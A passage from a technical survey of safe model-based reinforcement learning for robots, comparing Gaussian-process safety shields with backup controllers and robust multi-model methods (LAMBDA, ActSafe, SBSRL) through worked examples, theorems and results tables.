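Model exploitation can also correct itself. If training favours a route because the model is wrong about it, the robot soon drives that route and records what happens there. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* recommends alternating between data collection and model training for this reason. The model then improves fastest in the states the policy visits, which are also where the shield makes most of its checks. This is consistent with the AMBS results on PointGoal1, where violations seem to have been most frequent early in training. *SafeDojo* could not benefit from this correction because its policies trained only inside a world model fitted beforehand.

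Some experiments have found little model exploitation. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) compared a policy's total reward in the learned model with its real total reward on a simulated one-legged hopping robot. The two were highly correlated, which suggests that a policy may not exploit the model at all if the imagined rollouts are short enough. Rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and real total reward on a task that involved swinging up a simulated two-link pendulum, over three training runs with ten test episodes each. It attributes this to a short prediction horizon and to replanning at every step.

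Both results concern reward on a single task. They are weak evidence that a policy avoids rare safety violations, because a model can predict total reward well and still be wrong about a fall that happens once in a hundred crossings. Short rollouts also limit how far ahead a safety check can detect violations.

Some optimism in the model might be useful. *Models, Pixels, and Rewards* (2020) speculates that model errors can encourage exploration and so produce better data for later models, but its results are mixed. On a simulated running robot, the two best-performing models made pessimistic predictions about high-reward states they had not trained on, and a model with more optimistic predictions performed poorly. Optimism about safety is also a much more harmful way to explore, since the robot finds out that a route is dangerous by falling.

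In the shortcut example, the robot would need about 200 crossings to confirm, by counting falls alone, that a shortcut with a real risk of 15% is over the 10% limit by a margin of two standard errors. About 30 of those crossings would end in a fall. On average, two of the twenty shortcuts pass the first check, so after one is ruled out, the optimiser may choose the other.

*Beyond Conservatism* (2026) presents a method for learning from demonstrations in which the policy intended for use stays cautious where the model is uncertain, while a separate procedure chooses the real interactions that would most improve the model. In an agent with a shield, those interactions would still have to pass a safety check based on the model they are meant to correct.

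## Gaussian process models with a trusted backup controller

AMBS learns everything its shield relies on, whereas in Goodall's 2026 design the agent learns only how the system moves, and the designer supplies a working backup controller and an exact description of the safe states. The agent learns these dynamics with a set of Gaussian processes, one for each dimension of the state. The same Gaussian processes generate imagined rollouts to train the policy and predict where a proposed action will lead, with an error range that the shield uses in its check.

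For the robot beside the ledge, the designer would enter the position of the edge as a number. The model then only has to predict where the robot will be on the floor, and never has to predict a fall. The robot's motion on the floor is smooth, as common kernels assume.

### PILCO and Lyapunov functions

The model comes from PILCO, a 2011 method for learning controllers from very little data. Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, report that it learned to swing up and balance a pole on a real cart from 17.5 seconds of experience. PILCO fits Gaussian processes to recorded changes in the state, predicts a probability distribution for every step of an episode, and adjusts the controller to lower the expected cost. On a simulated version of the task, it succeeded 94.52% of the time when it accounted for the model's uncertainty,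 but never when it used only the mean predictions. When collisions were penalized, PILCO also found paths around obstacles without hitting any during training, because the policy kept its distance while the model was uncertain, but the method did not guarantee that it would avoid collisions.

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) uses a Gaussian process to prove safety. The method starts with a controller that works in a small region around a resting state, and a *Lyapunov function*, which assigns each state a number that acts like height in a valley. If every step from a region leads downhill, the system can't leave the region and eventually comes to rest. The Gaussian process gives an upper bound on the height after the next step, and the method accepts a region only if this bound is below the current height everywhere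 in the region. Data collected inside the region then reduces the model's uncertainty, which lets the region grow. A simulated pendulum trained this way never fell over. But the method tests a grid of states, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Goodall's shield avoids the grid by checking one action at a time, and only along the path the system would take afterwards.

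### How the shield checks an action

A *control invariant set* is a set of states that the system can stay in indefinitely, given suitable actions. The shield needs a slightly stronger property: the backup controller itself must keep the system in the set despite disturbances and sensor noise. If the robot's backup controller drives it to a parking spot one metre from the ledge and holds it there, the invariant set might contain the states in which the robot is close to that spot and moving slowly.

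A robot that never left this set would be safe but would never reach the door. The shield therefore lets the policy act in *recoverable* states. A state is recoverable if the robot can take the policy's proposed action, switch to the backup controller, and return to the invariant set within N steps without passing through an unsafe state. Because disturbances and noise are random, the shield requires this to hold with probability at least 1 − ε. The defaults are N = 20 and ε = 0.0001.

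Each check has five steps:

1. The shield starts from the measured state, with an uncertainty equal to the sensor noise.
2. The Gaussian processes predict the mean and covariance of the state after the proposed action.
3. They predict the following states up to step N, with the backup controller in charge.
4. The shield draws an ellipsoid around each predicted mean that extends 3.82 standard deviations in every direction.
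5. The action passes if every ellipsoid lies inside the safe set and the last one also lies inside the invariant set. Otherwise, the backup controller acts.

To apply the fifth step to the ledge, suppose the robot proposes speeding up, and the model predicts that the robot will come within 12 cm of the edge before the backup controller turns it round. If the standard deviation of that distance is 2 cm, the ellipsoid ends 12 − 3.82 × 2 = 4.4 cm before the edge, and the action can pass. If the standard deviation is 4 cm, the ellipsoid extends 3.3 cm beyond the edge, and the backup controller takes over. More data about braking on this floor could lower the standard deviation and make the same action acceptable.

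Steps 2 and 3 have to carry uncertainty forward from one prediction to the next. If Δ is the predicted change in the state and C is the covariance between the current state and that change, then

new mean = old mean + mean of Δ

new covariance = old covariance + covariance of Δ + C + Cᵀ

The terms with C can reduce the uncertainty. Suppose the robot's speed has a standard deviation of 4 cm/s, the backup controller removes half of any deviation at each step, and the model adds an uncertainty of 2 cm/s. The old variance is 16, the variance of the change is 4 + 4 = 8, and C is −8. The new variance is 16 + 8 − 8 − 8 = 8, so the standard deviation falls to 2.8 cm/s.

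Even if the current state follows a normal distribution, the next one generally doesn't, because the dynamics aren't linear. *Moment matching*, which PILCO also uses, computes the mean and covariance of the next state and then treats its distribution as normal. The backup controller's command is a linear function of the state, which helps keep this calculation manageable. If the backup controller were a neural network, the shield would have to use sampling.

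Sampling is slow when the permitted risk is tiny. To establish a risk of at most 0.0001 with 99% confidence, a shield would need about 46,000 sampled futures without a violation. AMBS could use only 512 because it allowed a risk of 10%. In a runtime test with a 20-step horizon, the analytic calculation took 1.7 seconds, while 5,000 sampled futures took 36 seconds. However, the computing time for exact Gaussian process predictions grows with the cube of the number of records, and Goodall expects the analytic method to have difficulties above about 20 state dimensions.

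### Training the policy on short rollouts

The policy trains on the same Gaussian processes, without the shield. Each batch starts from 32 recorded states and uses five model samples per state and 16 predicted steps per sample, for a total of up to 2,560 imagined steps. A critic estimates the reward beyond the last step.

If a predicted state is unsafe, the rollout ends and all later rewards count as zero. A policy that earns 1 per step but goes over the edge at step 5 collects about 5, while one that stays on the floor collects 16 plus the critic's estimate of later rewards. This discourages the policy from proposing actions that the shield would reject, without needing a cost weight or multiplier. But a large reward that arrives before the violation still counts in full. In the published learning curves, the policy was still unsafe at the end of training when it ran without the shield.

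Using a separate backup controller also limits model exploitation. In the AMBS check, every simulated action comes from a policy trained on the same model, whereas here only the first action does and the backup controller chooses the rest. The backup controller wasn't optimised against the Gaussian processes, so its part of the predicted path isn't biased towards their errors. However, the trained policy can still steer the robot into states where the model predicts braking incorrectly.

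Goodall's algorithm also stores the action that the system actually carried out, which avoids the mistake in the pseudocode by He and colleagues.

### Theorems 3.1 and 4.1

Theorem 3.1 covers the shield without the learned model. It assumes that every episode starts in the invariant set, that this set is safe, and that the backup controller can keep the system inside it. If the shield allows the policy's action at step t only when the risk of a failed recovery is at most εₜ, then the probability of any violation over T steps is at most the sum of the εₜ.

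The argument works because every approved action comes with a recovery plan. If the next check fails, the backup controller continues the last approved plan. A violation can happen only if one of these plans fails, so the probability of a violation is at most the sum of their risks. With a tolerance of 0.0001 per step, a 200-step episode is safe with a probability of at least 98%.

Theorem 4.1 states when the predictions of the Gaussian processes are good enough to establish that a state is recoverable. It has three conditions:

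- The real dynamics and the backup controller are *Lipschitz continuous*, which means that a small change in the state or action can't cause an arbitrarily large change in the outcome.
- The models are calibrated. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, their error always stays within a fixed multiple β of their stated uncertainty.
- The real distribution of each future state is close enough to normal for moment matching to be accurate.

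If all the ellipsoids lie in the safe set and one lies in the invariant set, the state is recoverable with the required probability. The whole guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

### Testing the assumptions

The most demanding assumptions are that a backup controller and an invariant set are available. Berkenkamp and colleagues objected to earlier methods that assumed a backup policy because it was unclear how to find one. In Goodall's experiments, the agent was not given the dynamics, but the designer derived the controllers and invariant sets from the true equations or the simulator. A real project would need an engineering model accurate enough to derive them, at least near the resting state.

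In the two road tasks, the only safety rule is a speed limit, so the controller just has to slow down, and the whole safe set is invariant. In the four obstacle tasks, the listed invariant set is the entire state space, including the obstacles. This contradicts the theorem's assumption that the set is safe, and the last part of the check always passes. Safety in these tasks depends on a separate argument that the robot will have stopped by step N.

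The calibration condition has a different problem, because the shield never uses β. It always draws its ellipsoids at 3.82 standard deviations, so the condition can be true while the ellipsoids are too small. The condition also compares the error with the sum of the variances, while Berkenkamp and colleagues use the sum of the standard deviations. If a standard deviation is 0.01, the variance is 0.0001, and β would have to be 100 times as large to cover the same error. In practice, Berkenkamp and colleagues also departed from their theory by fixing β at 2, because the theoretical value was too conservative. They acknowledged that the resulting confidence level applies to each state separately rather than to all states at once.

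Goodall tested the third condition by drawing 5,000 samples from the learned model at each step and checking whether they looked normally distributed. Most steps passed on the cartpole task, where a cart has to keep a pole upright. On the obstacle tasks, every step from 12 to 20 failed. The measured deviations were small, and with so many samples even a slight asymmetry is enough to fail the test. But the tests provide little evidence about the extreme outcomes that matter most for safety, because on average fewer than one of 5,000 samples from a normal distribution would lie more than 3.82 standard deviations out in a given direction. The samples also come from the model, so they can't show whether the model is right about the real system.

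These conditions don't cover another weakness of moment matching. Deisenroth and colleagues warn that PILCO treats uncertainty about the model as new, independent noise at every step, which can understate that uncertainty. Suppose the model's prediction of the robot's movement is off by about 1 cm per step. If the errors are independent, they add up to about 4.5 cm over 20 steps. If the brakes are weaker than the model predicts, the errors are all in the same direction and add up to 20 cm. Deisenroth and colleagues note that moment matching usually gives cautious estimates, which may partly offset this problem. *Pathwise Conditioning of Gaussian Processes* (2020) compares moment matching in PILCO with the alternative, sampling whole dynamics functions.

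### How much the ellipsoids cover

The 3.82 comes from the one-dimensional normal distribution, in which 99.993% of outcomes lie below the mean plus 3.82 standard deviations. The proof assumes that each ellipsoid contains at least 99.99% of the probability, but an ellipsoid of this size contains less because the state can leave it in more directions. The share works out to 99.93% in two dimensions, 99.4% in the cartpole's four dimensions, and only 80% in the 11 dimensions of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Covering 99.99% would take 4.85 standard deviations in four dimensions and 6.11 in eleven.

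The risk of crossing a safety limit is lower than these numbers imply. If an ellipsoid lies entirely on the safe side of a straight ledge, the probability that the robot is beyond the ledge is at most 0.007%, regardless of the number of dimensions. The same bound holds for a convex obstacle, because a flat boundary fits between the obstacle and the ellipsoid. The risks from several limits add up, but even the 22 faces of an 11-dimensional box together allow a risk of at most 0.15%.

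The number of steps matters more, because a state is recoverable only if the whole path is safe, but the proof applies the tolerance of 0.0001 to each predicted step separately. In an obstacle task with 20 predicted steps, the risks could add up to 0.002 per check. Over an episode of 200 steps, they could reach 0.4, so the proof would guarantee only 60% safety instead of 98%. The real risk is probably far lower, since most ellipsoids don't touch a limit and a path that is unsafe at one step is often still unsafe at the next.

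The shield could correct this by dividing the tolerance by 100, which would be enough for 20 steps with five limits each and would widen the ellipsoids by only about a quarter. A sampling method would need about 100 times as many sampled futures to make the same correction. But the corrected shield would rely on the assumption of a normal distribution for events with a probability of one in a million, where that assumption is hardest to test.

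### Results on ten tasks

Goodall ran each of ten simulated tasks five times. The comparison includes *constrained policy optimization* (CPO), which limits expected cost without a model, and DMPS, a shield that uses the exact dynamics. The DMPS tests were also easier because they had no disturbances or sensor noise. The table shows average results at the end of training. The Gaussian process shield and DMPS both had a measured safety probability of 1.000 on every task.

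| Task | Return, GP shield | Return, DMPS | Return, CPO | Safety probability, CPO | Listed lower bound, GP shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cartpole | 200.0 | 200.0 | 200.0 | 1.000 | 0.98 |
| cartpole2 | 30.7 | 65.1 | 152.0 | 0.980 | 0.98 |
| mountain_car | 91.3 | 81.2 | −30.4 | 0.995 | 0.90 |
| obstacle | 32.2 | 32.7 | 32.5 | 1.000 | 0.98 |
| obstacle2 | 22.9 | 20.2 | 15.3 | 0.939 | 0.98 |
| obstacle3 | 4.69 | 4.28 | 8.56 | 0.900 | 0.98 |
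| obstacle4 | 15.5 | 11.3 | 8.56 | 0.924 | 0.98 |
| road | 23.0 | 22.8 | 22.9 | 0.974 | 0.99 |
| road_2d | 23.9 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 0.969 | 0.99 |
| Hopper | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 | 0.976 | 0.90 |

Goodall counts seven tasks on which the Gaussian process shield had the highest return among the methods that were always safe. Two of these, cartpole and Hopper, are ties. On the harder obstacle tasks, the leads over DMPS are smaller than the reported standard errors. Still, matching a shield that is given the dynamics is a good result for one that has to learn them, particularly with noise.

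A measured safety probability of 1.000 also has limited precision. Even 100 episodes without a violation would be compatible with a true risk of about 3% per episode.

The table's caption gives a tolerance of 0.00001 per step, which doesn't match the listed bounds. That tolerance would give a bound of 0.998 over 200 steps and 0.99 over 1,000 steps. The listed bounds of 0.98 and 0.90 fit a tolerance of 0.0001, which is also the default setting and the value stated for Hopper. The same error seems to affect the number of samples, which the article gives as 46,000 for a tolerance of 0.00001, while the formula gives about 460,000. The road tasks have a limit of 200 steps, and their bound of 0.99 matches neither tolerance. None of the bounds includes δ, the probability that the models are not calibrated.

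The measured safety probabilities also leave out the start of training. The agent collects its first data by taking random actions, and the shield then relies on models trained on little data. Violations occurred in this phase, which Goodall attributes to imperfect calibration. This is consistent with Theorem 4.1, whose guarantee applies only once the models are calibrated, but an agent cannot be certain when that is. Since the theory assumes that every episode starts in the invariant set, the backup controller could in principle collect the first data safely, but those data would mostly show the system near its resting state. Berkenkamp and colleagues start from such a region and expand it only as the uncertainty falls.

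### The price on cartpole2 and Hopper

On cartpole2, the agent earns reward for getting the cart to a target velocity, not just for balancing the pole. The shielded agent had a return of 30.7, about a fifth of the 152.0 that CPO achieved with 98% safety. CPO's measured safety equals the shield's listed lower bound, so a user who would accept that bound might prefer CPO's final policy. However, CPO has no shield to protect the system while it learns.

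Uncertainty in the Gaussian processes probably explains only part of the loss. DMPS used the exact dynamics and still scored only 65.1, and an earlier version of it scored 43.2. All three shields require that the system can return to an invariant set and that a simple controller can keep it there. This requirement rules out some safe behaviour that is beyond the controller's abilities.

Hopper is the extreme case. The robot gets 1 point per step for staying upright and a bonus for moving forward. Its backup controller could stabilize it only in a tiny set of states around a standing position, so the shield classified nearly every state as unrecoverable and intervened at every step. The robot stood still for 1,000 steps and scored 1,000 points. This was safe, but the learned policy never acted, so the model could get no data on hopping.

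### Where the safety comes from

On Hopper, safety came entirely from prior knowledge. The backup controller would have kept the robot upright whatever the Gaussian processes predicted, as long as the shield kept rejecting the policy's actions. The same is true on the other tasks while the backup controller is running and the system stays in the invariant set.

When the policy acts, the learned model determines how far from the resting state the policy may take the system. A wrong approval can lead to a violation, as apparently happened early in training. The model adds no safety compared with running the backup controller alone, but it makes useful behaviour possible. The risk of that behaviour depends on how well calibrated the model is.

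Goodall suggests computing or optimising the backup controller during training, so that the method could work where no trusted controller exists. If that controller came from the same Gaussian processes, an error in how they model braking could affect the policy, the safety check and the recovery all at once, as in AMBS.

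## Requiring safety under many plausible models at once

Goodall's shield puts an error range around a single predicted path. An agent can instead keep many complete models that all fit its data and accept a policy only if it is safe in all of them.

Suppose the robot drives fast towards the ledge and starts braking 60 cm before it. Three models fit its records equally well, and they predict stopping distances of 40, 50 and 65 cm. The average is about 52 cm, so a check based on the average would approve the manoeuvre. A check that requires safety under all three models rejects it, because the robot goes over the edge in the third. If braking tests in the middle of the room later rule out the third model, the manoeuvre becomes acceptable.

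Write F for the set of plausible models, f̂ for the average model, and J_R(π, f) and J_C(π, f) for the expected total reward and cost of policy π in model f. The agent then solves a *robust optimisation* problem:

maximise J_R(π, f̂) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π, f) ≤ d for every model f in F

The constraint uses the highest cost that any plausible model predicts, while the objective uses an average prediction of reward. Some versions instead use the highest reward that any plausible model predicts, so that the agent tries promising behaviour it knows little about. This is acceptable because overestimating reward leads only to a disappointing crossing, which also supplies data to correct the model, whereas underestimating cost can lead to a fall.

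If the set of models F contains the real dynamics, every policy's worst predicted cost over F is at least as high as its real cost. An unsafe policy therefore can't satisfy the constraint by exploiting model errors. This protection depends on F containing the real dynamics and on being able to compute the worst case over so many models.

### LAMBDA: five versions of one world model

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to agents that learn from camera images. Its agent, *LAMBDA*, trains one Dreamer-type world model but treats the network's weights as uncertain. It tracks how the weights vary during training, fits a normal distribution to them, and draws five sets of weights. Each set gives a slightly different world model, and this takes less memory and computation than an ensemble of separately trained networks.

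LAMBDA runs the same policy for 15 steps in all five models. It then trains the policy on the highest reward estimate and the highest cost estimate, which can come from different models, using an augmented Lagrangian objective. If the cost estimates are 18, 20, 21, 23 and 27 and the limit is 25, the multiplier on cost rises because the highest estimate exceeds the limit, even though the average is only 21.8.

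The tests used six Safety Gym tasks with a cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode. The last column converts the reported cost per training step to cost per 1,000-step episode.

| Task | Final reward | Final cost | Average cost per 1,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 18.8 | 11.2 | 34 |
| PointGoal2 | 13.3 | 9.1 | 43 |
| CarGoal1 | 16.7 | 23.1 | 36 |
| PointPush1 | 0.3 | 21.4 | 17 |
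| PointButton1 | 5.4 | 21.7 | 38 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 5.9 | 11.4 | 46 |

LAMBDA was the only agent in the comparison that met the limit on all six tasks. CPO earned more reward on three of them but exceeded the limit on every one. In a separate test, a version of LAMBDA that averaged over the five models found policies that were less safe and earned less reward, and it failed to learn PointButton1. LAMBDA itself failed to learn PointPush1 because the box the robot pushes hides the goal from its camera. LAMBDA succeeded when the box was partly transparent.

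The final policies were safe, but the average cost during training was above 25 on five of the six tasks. LAMBDA starts with random actions and a model that contains no information about the hazards, and five variants of that model are no more informative than one. As and colleagues describe safety during learning as an open question.

### ActSafe: exploring to enlarge the safe set

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) addresses that question. Its theory assumes the designer can supply at least one policy that is already safe, perhaps from a simulator or recorded demonstrations. The agent runs this policy, and as the data narrow the set of plausible models, more policies become provably safe.

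An agent that seeks only reward may never enlarge its safe set this way. The robot in the braking example would reach the door faster if it could prove that it stops within 60 cm, but the proof requires braking tests in the middle of the room, which earn no reward by themselves. Optimism about reward doesn't help, because the fast approach is still forbidden and the allowed policies gain no reward from extra braking.

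*ActSafe* therefore starts with an exploration phase in which the only reward is the model's epistemic uncertainty along the path. The agent picks the most informative policy from its safe set, and after a fixed number of episodes it switches to the real reward. For a Gaussian process that satisfies the usual calibration conditions, *ActSafe* proves that, with high probability, every episode's expected cost is within the limit. It also proves that the agent comes close to the best policy it can safely reach, but the number of exploration episodes this requires grows at least with the sixth power of the episode length. Doubling the length therefore requires at least 64 times as many episodes.

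The full method is hard to implement with continuous states and actions. In the version for camera images, *ActSafe* trains an ensemble of world models and replaces the worst-case cost with

predicted cost + λ × disagreement between the models

For a large enough λ, this overestimates the real cost, but As and colleagues tune λ, so their theorem no longer applies.

*ActSafe* also replaces the Lagrangian method, which reacts only after the policy has exceeded the cost limit, with a *logarithmic barrier*, a penalty that grows to infinity as the predicted cost approaches that limit. In a direct comparison, the Lagrangian version of *ActSafe* violated the constraint during learning, while the barrier version satisfied it but earned slightly less reward.

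With Gaussian processes, *ActSafe* incurred no safety cost while exploring two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart. A version that planned with the average model was unsafe. However, *ActSafe* ended with a lower reward than its less cautious competitors. On Safety Gym, it had much lower costs than LAMBDA and slightly lower rewards, but it first collected data for 200,000 steps (200 full episodes, or 4% of the training budget) in which violations did not count. A robot beside a real ledge would need some other protection during those episodes.

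In another experiment, the agent explored a simulated environment for 300,000 steps before the researchers changed the robot's motors and the floor's damping. Without the pessimistic cost and the barrier, the agent did not always stay safe after the change.

*ActSafe* uses its first episodes only for exploration. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) presents SOOPER, which explores optimistically and falls back on a conservative policy when a pessimistic estimate requires it. SOOPER's imagined rollouts end where the conservative policy would take over.

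### SBSRL: a finite sample of possible worlds

LAMBDA and *ActSafe* both define safety as a worst case over all plausible models, then approximate it with a heuristic. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) wanted a guarantee for a method that an agent could actually compute. Their method, *SBSRL*, replaces the infinite set of models with M random samples.

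A Gaussian process defines a probability distribution over functions, and each sample from it is one complete description of how the robot might move. The sample gives the same answer whenever the robot returns to the same state and action, so a sampled robot with weak brakes has them throughout the crossing. Moment matching instead treats model uncertainty as fresh noise at every step. *SBSRL* works as follows:

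1. Before learning, it draws M functions from the prior Gaussian process, which is centred on a prior model from a simulator or old records.
2. After each episode, it refits the Gaussian process and clips every sampled function to the new confidence range. If the data show that the robot stops within 45 to 55 cm, a sample that predicted 65 cm now predicts 55 cm.
3. It picks the policy with the highest reward under the average model, subject to a cost constraint in every sample and a requirement to explore.
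4. It runs this policy for one episode and adds the data.

The third step solves this problem, in which f₁ to f_M are the clipped samples:

maximise J_R(π, f̂)

subject to J_C(π, fₘ) ≤ d − Δ_ζ for m = 1, …, M

and U(π, f̂) ≥ u_min

U is the model's total uncertainty along the predicted path, and u_min is the least that each episode must contribute to learning.

The margin Δ_ζ is needed because none of the samples will match reality exactly. Suppose one sample differs from the real dynamics by at most ζ in every coordinate, for every state and action. Its cost for any policy can then differ from the real cost by at most

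Δ_ζ = ζ √D T² C_max / σ

where D is the number of state dimensions, T is the number of steps, C_max is the highest cost per step and σ is the standard deviation of the system's random noise. A policy that meets the stricter limit in this sample therefore meets the original limit in reality. Nobody knows which sample is the close one, so the policy must satisfy the constraint in all of them.

### Exploration as a requirement

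Agents often explore because their objective includes a bonus equal to a weight times the model's uncertainty. Suppose the robot has three crossings that are safe in every sample. A familiar route has a reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 0.5, a new route has a reward of 9 and an uncertainty of 2, and a tour of the room's corners has a reward of 1 and an uncertainty of 5. With a bonus weight of 0.5, the robot takes the familiar route and learns little. With a weight of 1 it takes the new route, and with a weight of 3 it tours the corners.

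*SBSRL* would require an uncertainty of at least 1, for example, and then choose the new route, the best crossing that qualifies. If the familiar route already had an uncertainty of 1.5, the requirement would change nothing and the robot would maximise reward. The agent stops exploring once no safe policy is uncertain enough to qualify. The model is then accurate for all safe policies, and the agent picks the one with the highest predicted reward.

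The threshold still needs tuning, because its theoretical value is hard to estimate. If it is too high, no policy qualifies and exploration stops early. If it is very low, the agent needs more episodes. A poor choice should affect only reward and learning speed, since the cost constraint is separate. On the pendulum task, *SBSRL* reached a good policy faster than *ActSafe* with three or five episodes of pure exploration.

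### Lemma 2 and the number of samples

How many samples does it take for one of them to be close to reality? Vignola and colleagues adapt a result from *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025), which also enforces constraints on all sampled functions at once but plans a new control sequence as the system runs. Their Lemma 2 says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, one of the samples is within ζ of the real dynamics everywhere if

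M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p), with p = exp(−D (B²/2 + φ(ζ)))

Here p is a lower bound on the chance that a single sample is close enough, so the probability that all M samples miss is at most (1 − p)^M. B is an upper bound on how far the real dynamics are from the prior model. The term φ(ζ) measures how rarely a random function stays within ζ of the prior mean everywhere, and it grows as ζ shrinks.

For a system with four state dimensions, B = 2, and φ(ζ) = 3 (about one random function in 20 stays that close in a single dimension), p is e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion, so 95% confidence requires about 1.5 billion samples. Vignola and colleagues used 30 in their Gaussian process experiments. For 30 samples to satisfy the lemma at 95% confidence, each would need a 9.5% chance of being close to reality everywhere.

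Even φ(ζ) = 3 is probably far too optimistic, because ζ must be tiny to keep the margin small. Suppose an episode has 200 steps, the cost is at most 1 per step, the noise is 1 cm, and the designer can accept a margin of 1. The formula for Δ_ζ then limits ζ to about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre. A larger ζ would need fewer samples, but the margin would soon be as large as the whole cost limit.

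The bound is so large because its conditions are much stricter than safety usually requires. A sample has to match reality in every corner of the room and at every speed, including states that no sensible policy visits. The match also has to be close, although a sample with weaker brakes than the real robot's would give just as much protection at the ledge. The samples also come from the prior, before any data, so most describe robots very unlike the real one. Clipping corrects them later, but the lemma doesn't account for that.

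A small number of samples can therefore work in practice, though without the guarantee. If each sampled model has a one in ten chance of showing the policy to be at least as dangerous as it really is, the chance that 30 independent samples all underestimate the danger is 4%. With five samples, the chance is 59%.

### What the guarantee needs and what it limits

Theorem 1 states that if the number of samples satisfies Lemma 2, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode of learning. One δ bounds the chance that no sample is close to reality, and the other bounds the chance that the Gaussian process is miscalibrated. The theorem also assumes normally distributed noise and two kinds of prior knowledge.

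The designer must know B, an upper bound on a norm of the difference between the real dynamics and the prior model. The norm grows with the size of the difference and how abruptly it changes. With the usual smooth kernels, no finite B is large enough for a floor that switches from dry to slippery at a sharp line, unless the prior model already includes that line. If B is too small, the guarantee no longer applies, and the data may not reveal the mistake. Setting B too high makes the method impractical. In the four-dimensional example, raising B from 2 to 4 multiplies the required number of samples by about 26 billion.

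The designer also needs an initial policy that is safe, with some margin, under every model B allows. For the robot, this might be a slow crossing along the far wall that keeps it on the floor even with the weakest brakes considered possible. Goodall's shield needs a backup controller that works on the real system, whereas this policy has to work on every system the real one might be. A larger B makes such a policy harder to find.

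By Theorem 2, *SBSRL* also stops after a finite number of episodes with a policy that is nearly optimal among those it can reach by gradual safe changes. If the floor has a hole in the middle and the initial policy passes it on the left, the robot may never find a better route on the right, because every gradual shift from one side to the other leads through the hole.

The guarantee limits expected cost per episode and does not rule out individual violations, as Vignola and colleagues state. If a fall has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.05, a robot could fall in one crossing out of 20, or almost four times in 75 episodes, and still stay within the limit. The limit can't be set to zero here, because the initial policy's expected cost must be below it by a positive margin and costs can't be negative.

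### Gaussian process experiments

Vignola and colleagues first tested *SBSRL* on the pendulum and cart tasks, with five runs each. It met the cost limit in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. A version that applied the constraint only to the average model broke the limit on both tasks.

For speed and a fair comparison with *ActSafe*, these main experiments used *TS1*, which draws a fresh random prediction at every step, instead of the sampling method from the theory. A separate test compared three ways of sampling, each with 30 samples. Rewards are negative because they measure distance from the target position. The last column shows the worst violation in each run, averaged over five runs.

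| Task | Sampling method | Final reward | Worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Functions from the prior, as in the theory | −190.3 | 0 |
| | New functions from the updated model each episode | −195.6 | 0 |
| | TS1 | −185.5 | 0 |
| Cart | Functions from the prior, as in the theory | −274.8 | 0 |
| | New functions from the updated model each episode | −275.1 | 0.025 |
| | TS1 | −274.8 | 0 |

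The reported average and standard deviation for the one non-zero entry are consistent with a small violation in one of five runs. The three methods performed almost equally well, so these tasks give little reason to prefer one over the others.

On other tasks the choice could matter, because with TS1 the errors are independent from step to step and largely cancel, as they do with moment matching. For example, the robot with weak brakes overshoots by 20 cm over 20 steps, and the model's uncertainty is 1 cm per step. The worst of 30 robots sampled with TS1 typically overshoots by only about 9 cm. If each sampled robot keeps the same error throughout, the worst one typically overshoots by about 41 cm, and at least one almost certainly overshoots as far as the real robot.

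### The neural ensemble and the race car

Exact Gaussian processes are too slow for large problems, so Vignola and colleagues built a second version with an ensemble of five neural networks. A rollout follows each network's predictions separately, and the cost critic takes the network's index as an extra input so it can estimate a separate cost for each. An augmented Lagrangian method then pushes the policy to satisfy all five constraints. The exploration requirement uses the networks' disagreement as its measure of uncertainty.

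This version is a heuristic, and the theorems do not apply to it. There is no proof that at least one of the five networks is close to reality, and networks trained on the same records can agree and still be wrong.

The hardware test used a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a target behind a stack of tyres. The controller ran 60 times a second and received the last five measurements and commands, 45 numbers in all, to compensate for delays. The safety constraint limited the kinetic energy lost in collisions to 15 per episode, so light contact with the tyres was acceptable. Before learning began, a safe but mediocre policy drove the car for 25,000 steps, or about seven minutes, to supply data for the ensemble.

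Over the next 75 episodes, *SBSRL* achieved a higher reward than the initial policy while its average cost stayed within the limit. A version that constrained only the average cost estimate started from the same data and had higher costs during training. The results support the benefit of pessimism, but they are averages over three runs and provide little evidence about rare, severe crashes.

Vignola and colleagues tested the ensemble version on five simulated tasks, including controlling a race car, a humanoid and a four-legged robot. For each task, they trained five initial models from recorded data and continued training from each with five random seeds, for a total of 25 runs. *SBSRL* met the limit throughout training and earned more reward than the baselines that stayed safe. The baselines included SOOPER and MBPO, an ensemble method without pessimism. MBPO exceeded the limit on some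 tasks.

### The price of more models

Adding a model can raise the worst predicted cost but never lower it. Suppose a policy's predicted cost averages 20 across the plausible models, with a standard deviation of 2, and the limit is 25. If the estimates are independent, the highest is typically about 22.3 with five models, 24.1 with 30 and 25.0 with 100. The same policy therefore passes comfortably with five models but fails about half the time with 100. When Vignola and colleagues enlarged the ensemble on a cart task, the policy stayed further below the cost limit and earned slightly less reward, although five networks were enough to keep it safe.

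In theory, more samples can also reduce caution, because they make it more likely that one of them is very close to reality, which allows a smaller margin Δ_ζ. This only happens with enough samples for Lemma 2's guarantee to hold, which is far more than 5 or 30.

Computation grows in proportion to the number of models, because the agent must simulate each candidate policy in every model. Much of this work can run in parallel, and it happens between episodes, so it need not slow the robot's control loop. But the agent must also train and store any neural networks it uses as models, which is why LAMBDA samples the weights of one network and SBSRL limits its ensemble to five models.

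Caution also slows exploration. If a policy fails in even one overly pessimistic model, the agent never runs it and gets no data from it, just as with an action that a shield blocks. The agent then has to rule out that model using policies it already considers safe. If the floor beside the ledge is more slippery than the rest, braking elsewhere won't show how far the robot slides there.

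## Safety checks that use evidence from outside the shared model

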